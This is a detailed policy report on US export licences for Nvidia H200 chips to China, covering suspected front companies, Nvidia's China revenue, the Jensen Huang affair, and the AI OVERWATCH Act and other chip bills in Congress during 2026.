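Two little-known companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, appear in Nvidia's licence applications. Mast described them as suspected "smuggling fronts". "Both are fake companies," he said, adding that it would be "of tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them.

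The New York Times had already reported in September that BIS approved Maginfra, and on 7 November that it approved New Matrix. BIS had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). An assembler receives the chips from Nvidia, builds them into servers and passes these on to the company that will use them, so it has the chips before the buyer that BIS has screened receives them.

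Reporters who went to New Matrix's registered address, in an industrial park in north-west Beijing, found an empty building with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. The company was about 17 months old, and its owner had links to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to that fund. In *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, a Taiwanese account of the investigation, 彭 (2026) stresses that this was the analysts' inference and not a government finding.

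*Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that Maginfra's office was also empty, but that the company shares patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military. These links suggest that a real business stands behind Maginfra. If so, Maginfra is not a fake company, and the concern is that a barred company was using a new name.

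That could break the January rule's ban on Entity List companies even if every chip reached the approved buyer. Suppose Maginfra passed H200s to Inspur, which built them into servers and delivered them to Tencent. Tencent would have its licensed chips, but Inspur would have earned money and experience from a sale it was not allowed to join. If Inspur kept some of the chips or sent them elsewhere, that would be diversion too.

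None of the findings shows that either happened. A company can leave an office or register at an address it doesn't use, and the reports do not give the number of chips BIS licensed through New Matrix (AiSeek, *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips*, 2026). Neither company replied to questions from CNBC. But the reporters needed no secret intelligence for their visits, and an assembler of AI servers needs a workshop, engineers and a power supply, which BIS could have asked to see before it approved the licence.

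Nvidia said that its limited shipments under the H200 programme "were legal and authorized by BIS". That statement responds to the charge that Nvidia broke the rules, but does not address whether BIS knew who was handling the chips. The committee also raised doubts about a third company, Aivres Systems, which appears on several of Nvidia's applications.

Around two dozen firms had received licences by November, according to HardverFokusz.hu, compared with about ten that Reuters counted in May. The higher number reflects later approvals and probably also includes assemblers. Assemblers make it harder to check where chips went, because BIS has to follow each chip through every company that handles it and has few staff overseas.

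### From "minimal" exports to $2.4 billion

On 17 November Nvidia reported that sales of H200s and related chips in China had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. Kessler had testified four months earlier that exports were minimal. Both statements can be true, because the quarter began in late July, after his testimony. The first sizeable deliveries reported in the press came in August.

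Nvidia told investors in August that it had assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its forecast for the quarter.

Nvidia did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion represented. At $27,000 each, the price Chinese buyers were reportedly offered, it would be about 89,000 H200s. In the previous quarter, AiSeek reports, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's revenue from all products that quarter was $96.2 billion, so H200 sales to China were below $0.96 billion, or fewer than about 36,000 chips at the same price. That puts the total by 25 October at roughly 90,000 to 125,000 chips, which is 10% to 14% of the number BIS had licensed by May.

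Press reports suggest that about 50,000 chips were delivered, around half of these totals. Nvidia may have counted chips as sold once they reached Hong Kong, even if Beijing had not let them across the border.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November are much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, or $11 billion across all products. Either Nvidia had not yet sold most of those chips, or the 600,000 figure is too high. If Nvidia still owned them, it could send them elsewhere, and China was further from a sudden gain in computing power than the number suggests.

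The $2.4 billion in shipments was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, and Rasgon called them "a rounding error". At the same price, the approved sales were worth nearly $24 billion. The 90,000 to 125,000 chips shipped were equivalent to between 10% and 14% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026. That is more than the quantity described as "trivial" in July but far below what the critics had feared in January.

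Nvidia then stopped the sales. On 17 November, Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive at the time, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The last shipment must have left before then, but its exact date is unclear. Beijing was still admitting few chips, and Nvidia was in a political crisis, so the company had more than one reason to stop. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia still had American permission. Because it stopped by choice, it could resume sales as long as its licences remain valid.

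### Huang's resignation and return

The crisis began with news reports that Jensen Huang had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, and that US officials suspected the executive of spying for China. On 8 November, Huang acknowledged an affair, and he resigned as chief executive four days later (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). The details of his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive were still unclear when he resigned (Associated Press, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). China's government called the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China" (The Jerusalem Post, *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*). Megaspeed said it took its duty to obey US export law "extremely seriously".

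On 23 November, within two weeks of Huang's departure, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident his return posed "no national security risk". It did not name the officials or describe what they said. A committee of independent directors is still investigating what Nvidia described as reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

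Lawmakers of both parties called for inquiries. Moolenaar said Congress needed to know what privileged information Chinese intelligence might have obtained through Huang, and whether it had influenced his views and, through him, American policy. He said Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls, and that the reports shed "a whole new light on that discussion". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported an investigation but said it would be wrong to make assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked what the administration had done once it learned of the relationship, and whether anyone had told officials not to investigate.

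The allegation has limited bearing on the H200 decision. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from China, which is enough to explain why Huang lobbied for the sales. His arguments about Huawei and software are public, so anyone can check them without knowing his motives. Beijing also kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had wanted him to win approval for them. The more direct risk is that a foreign government might have learned about Nvidia's customers, products or talks with US officials, or found ways to get chips around the controls.

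Any chips that Megaspeed diverted would also be a separate problem, because the January rule does not cover a company that buys Nvidia's chips for data centres elsewhere in Asia. Such a company can deal in Blackwells as well as H200s.

### The November rule on leased chips

The administration's first policy response to the Huang affair dealt with that wider market. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in data centres in third countries (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had directed and written it, which is unusual for an export rule that BIS administers.

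The gap in controls on remote access had existed since the controls began, and the January rule restricted such access only for the chips it covered. BIS had already addressed a related gap on 31 May, when it issued guidance on sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Huizenga told Kessler in July that the guidance seemed to let those companies keep any Blackwells they had obtained "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called his answers a "circle" and "unacceptable". The leasing rule raises the same problem of how to treat chips already in use, because Chinese developers were already renting chips when it came out.

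The new rule partly addresses the criticism that the administration was giving Chinese developers too many ways to get American chips. It also makes licensed H200s more valuable, because a developer that loses its rented chips has more reason to buy H200s or smuggle chips. Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments the next day, so for the moment Chinese developers faced limits on both renting chips and buying H200s.

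The rule's effectiveness will depend on whether cloud companies can tell who their customers are. Critics found the same weakness in the January rule, but this time many of the data centres belong to companies outside China that have their own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Investors saw some risk to Nvidia's business. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that the company "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about sales to Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI developers.

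### The December interviews

The chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs, Intelligence and China committees asked Huang to sit for a transcribed interview on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to sit for one on 2 December. Tim Scott invited Huang to a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and Commerce Secretary Lutnick to another on 10 December. Nvidia said Huang answered questions from Congress for about 15 hours in all.

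Most of what is known about Teter's interview comes from Meeks, who has opposed the sales from the start. *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his account. According to Meeks, Huang said that Teter had final responsibility for export rules, customer screening and relations with officials, while Teter said that compliance was the job of "a group of people". If Meeks has summarised them fairly, Nvidia's two most important witnesses disagreed about who decides whether a customer is safe. Nvidia's search for a chief compliance officer suggests that its board wanted this responsibility to be clearer.

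Meeks said Teter also told lawmakers that he did not know of any checks on H200s after they were shipped to China. BIS may have inspected the chips without telling him. But the January rule relies on exporters to vouch for their buyers, and a general counsel who had seen inspection results could better judge the next application. His answer adds to doubts about enforcement after delivery, which was already the weakest part of the rule.

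Meeks said that Huang had acknowledged under oath that China received some diverted chips, though EconoTimes notes that these were not necessarily Nvidia's. Courts had already dealt with smuggled Nvidia chips, as in the Hao Global case. House Republicans called the issue a "complex problem" in a summary and said that Huang could not recall details of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, including how much Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and how it had vetted the company. Nvidia described software and a global intelligence team that it would use to monitor its supply chains.

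Meeks said he would have more questions for both men in 2027. Control of Congress changes hands in January, so he may be able to demand documents and witnesses without Republican help. The licence records stop in May 2026. Useful records to request next would cover the months when chips were being shipped and show which companies assembled the chips into servers, where the servers went, and whether any American official has seen them there.

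## What Congress did about it

By early December 2026, Congress was close to writing into law a ban on Blackwell sales to China. The measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would still allow H200 sales but would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before licensing one.

Brian Mast introduced the bill on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. His first draft gave Congress a right of review but contained no ban. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee added the ban on the most advanced chips.

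### Which chips the bill covers

Mast offered a later version in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) divides data-centre chips into two groups. BIS could license "covered" chips for China after Congress had time to review the sale, but would have to refuse every application for "restricted" ones.

A chip is covered if its TPP is at least 4,800 (or somewhat less if its processor is dense) or if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. It is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000. The table shows how these limits apply to particular chips.

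| Chip | TPP | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Review | Memory bandwidth of about 3,900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Review | TPP between 4,800 and 21,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 to 21,000 | Review | TPP just under 21,000 |
| B30A (planned) | about 28,000 | Ban | TPP over 21,000 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | Ban | TPP over 21,000 |
| A new chip first marketed in mid-2026 | 10,000 | Ban | Launch date |

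Mast's bill uses the same limit of 21,000 that BIS chose for its January rule, so it separates the H200 from Blackwell at the same point as the administration did. The last row reflects a clause meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip for the Chinese market, as it did with the H20. The clause restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 if its TPP reaches 4,800, so Nvidia could sell China the H200 but not a newer, slower chip that reaches that limit.

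The bill applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, wherever the chips are going. ByteDance would therefore face the same review for a data centre in Malaysia as for one in Beijing.

Existing licences for covered chips would end on the day the bill became law, including those for the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to state whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, as Sacks had argued it would. The administration could decide how long the freeze lasted by choosing when to send the strategy.

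### How the 30-day review works

Under the June text, a licence for H200s would go through these steps:

1. BIS sends the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, naming the buyer and the number of chips.
2. BIS certifies that the sale meets several security conditions and attaches the analysis behind each certification.
3. BIS waits at least 30 days, or 60 if it sends the papers between 10 July and 7 September.
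4. BIS can issue the licence unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days.

The joint resolution in the last step must be enacted like any other law, so after both chambers pass it by simple majorities, it goes to the president, who can veto it. Congress could not remove the president from the procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without presenting its own decision to the president. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators could uphold the veto and keep Congress from blocking the sale.

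The 30-day deadline makes this even harder, because the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Congress would need to pass a resolution within about 18 days to be sure the president acted before the deadline, and it would then have to override any veto in the remaining time. It could still pass a law against the sale later, but Nvidia might have shipped the chips by then.

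Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. Its text, in U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), has the same limits and waiting period but no clause on joint resolutions. The omission changes little in practice, because Congress can pass a law against a sale at any time, and the president can veto such a law just as he can a joint resolution.

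The certifications could be a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than the vote. Both texts require BIS to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. An official could hardly sign that for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's advantage over China in total installed computing power. Every chip sold to China reduces that advantage slightly, so a strict reading would rule out all sales. A court or committee might accept a looser reading, but an administration that wanted to approve sales would have to justify its interpretation in writing.

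### Fifty years of reviewing arms sales

Mast modelled the review on the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major weapons sales since 1976. He told the committee that if "we were just talking about war games on Xbox," Huang could sell as many chips as he liked.

None of the about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms sales law has blocked a sale, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, finds that the useful work happens before the formal notice. The State Department shows proposed sales to the committees in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead. Staff ask for classified briefings, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can place a "hold" on a sale. The department usually waits until the objection is settled.

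Holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite one. Holds work because the president avoids a public quarrel that could offend the buyer's government, and Congress gets a say without having to vote on every sale. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, because Mast's bill is meant to constrain an administration that disagrees with it.

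The comparison with arms sales is also imperfect because the customers differ. Most American weapons go to allies, so members who object to a sale have to weigh the damage to an alliance. They would have less reason to hold back over a sale to Tencent. But a fighter jet can take years to build and deliver, which gives Congress time to reconsider, while Nvidia could ship H200s from stock within weeks.

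The arms sales record is therefore good evidence that Congress would rarely, if ever, block an H200 licence by resolution. The review could still be useful, because BIS would have to name each buyer to Congress before the sale. Mast published the first detailed licence records only in November 2026, months after BIS had approved the sales.

### The committee vote of 21 January

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, a week after Pottinger testified before it. Two Republicans, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted no without explaining why at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. McCormick had welcomed the H200 sales the week before. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present", which counts for neither side.

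Although the vote was lopsided, lawmakers disagreed about the H200. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to ban its sale to China. He had introduced a bill to do so on 18 December, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). All 13 co-sponsors were Democrats, and the committee had not taken up the bill. Meeks voted for Mast's bill because it would delay H200 sales and ban Blackwell sales for at least two years.

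Gabe Amo proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The statement would have had no legal force, but it was the closest the committee came to voting on Trump's decision. Members rejected it along party lines. Although Mast opposed the sales himself, he said the statement would "disregard" the security conditions in his bill. He had told Sacks on X that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite".

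Days before the vote, Sacks had shared a post that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and added, "Correct." About a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days. Khawam notes that they used the same phrases and that two posts contained the same typo. Several claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China, although it would only let Congress block them.

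The publication *Model Republic* investigated the posts and found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm, but did not identify who had paid for the campaign. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but nobody has shown that Nvidia was behind the posts.

### Should Congress have a say?

Sacks was right that the bill would restrict the president. Some opponents went further and argued that it would invade the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports only because Congress has passed laws letting them. The defence bill for 1999 is also a close precedent. In that bill, Congress responded to fears about technology reaching China by reclassifying commercial satellites as defence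 articles, which moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

The bill's ban on Blackwell sales would stop a president from offering them to Beijing in return for something more valuable, and the bill has no emergency waiver. Khawam would prefer to apply the review to Blackwell as well, because a ban can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone, while a review lets a president quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes. But Trump had already ruled out Blackwell sales, so a ban would only remove an option he said he did not want. The bill's supporters wanted a law because he might change his mind, as he had over the H20.

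Issa objected, telling the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator." He worried that the review could delay chip production and suggested moving it to the start of the application process.

An extra 30 days for each application would not have added much delay, since Nvidia said that its H200 approvals took more than half a year, and BIS had approved only 21 applications by May. Issa's point about expertise was stronger, because committee staff cannot test whether a data centre in China is secure. But they can ask obvious questions, and earlier notice might have led someone in Congress to ask about New Matrix, a company that BIS cleared with an empty building as its registered address.

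### Into the defence bill

The critics had tried to legislate before Trump approved the H200 sales. In October 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act as part of its National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill outstanding American orders before exporting to countries such as China, and stopped them offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the act, and negotiators left it out of the final NDAA. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision on 3 December, five days before Trump announced the H200 sales.

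The next day senators of both parties proposed the Secure and Feasible Exports Act. For at least 30 months, it would have halted licences for any chip more powerful than those already approved for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). At the time that meant any chip more powerful than the H20, so the bill would have blocked the H200.

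In 2026, Banks again tried to pass chip legislation through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because a president finds it much harder to reject than a separate chip bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and it overrode Trump's veto of the one for fiscal 2021.

In June more than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to include five export control measures, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the think tank where Pottinger works. On 14 July Banks announced that the AI OVERWATCH Act would be in the Senate's bill. The act and two other chip bills were in the manager's amendment, a single package of changes that senior senators agree to add to a bill.

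The outcome remained uncertain after the announcement. *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, notes that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, that the administration had not publicly given its view of the three chip bills, and that the technology industry strongly opposed them. China's embassy in Washington also objected, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

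The bills divided Trump's own side. In late August three right-leaning groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep them in the final text (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). A month later Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften them (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had acted (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

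In November, the reports about Huang and the former Megaspeed executive made it harder for members of Congress to side with Nvidia. On the day he resigned, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

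Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he was signalling support for the bills "for the first time". At the hearing Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), although the bill he had just accepted would not block H200 sales there.

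Banks reminded Huang of the GAIN AI Act at the hearing. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat that bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### The other chip bills

Three more bills deal with ways around the controls. To combat smuggling, the **Chip Security Act** would require companies to track advanced chips after export, by location or by checking inventories. Bill Huizenga's version, another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* from the House Rules Committee, would first require the government to study which tracking methods are reliable. Nvidia has already announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States must install its tracking software.

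The **MATCH Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them. The bill may matter more for China's long-term supply of computing power than any decision about the H200, because it affects how many chips Huawei can have made in China.

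The **Remote Access Security Act**, which the House passed in January, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Scott's agreement did not include it as a separate bill, but Faisal reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act now contains language on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick. A law would give the department's November rule on leased chips a firmer legal basis.

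The package would largely meet most of the requests Pottinger made in January, but it would not reverse the H200 decision.

### What the bill would mean for the H200

The AI OVERWATCH Act changed several times in its first year, and the H200 was subject to review in every version.

| Version | H200 | Blackwell | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast's draft, December 2025 | Review | Review | 30 days to block a sale |
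| House committee, January 2026 | Review | Ban for at least two years | 30 days to block a sale |
| Banks's Senate bill, April | Review | Ban, with limits fixed for at least two years | 30 days' notice |
| Senate defence bill, July | Certification to Congress | Ban for 18 months | Receives certifications |
| Agreement reported in December | Review | Ban for at least 18 months | 30 days to block a sale |

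The change from two years to 18 months is probably larger than it looks. In Banks's April bill and Mast's June text, the ban had no end date. The two years applied only to the limits that define a restricted chip, which BIS could not change for two years after the administration delivered its strategy. After that, BIS could have relaxed the limits only if a majority of the agencies on an export committee agreed and the change did not harm national security. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, describes the July version as extending Trump's existing policy for 18 months. If that period began in late December 2026, it would end in June 2028, and Trump could then allow Blackwell sales during his last seven months or so in office.

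The July version also seems more lenient on H200 sales. By Banks's description, the Commerce Department would certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, use up foundry capacity, break existing rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. Exporters already have to promise much the same under the January rule. Banks does not mention the certification that a buyer will never support China's military, even indirectly, which might have ruled out Tencent. The government would at least have to certify each sale itself instead of relying on Nvidia's assurances.

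Banks presented this as support for Trump, saying the bill "codifies" the controls in the H200 rule. That is a fair description, and it shows how far the bill had moved from Meeks's aim of stopping the sales. A law based on the January rule would make the H200 policy harder for a later president to loosen, but it would also give the sales legal standing from Congress for the first time.

Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December, although Bloomberg reported that it could appear that week. It was still unclear whether the bill would cancel existing licences, how strict its certifications would be, whether it would freeze new licences until the administration delivered its strategy, and whether Trump would accept the chip provisions. Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s to China, so even the strictest version would have little immediate effect on sales.
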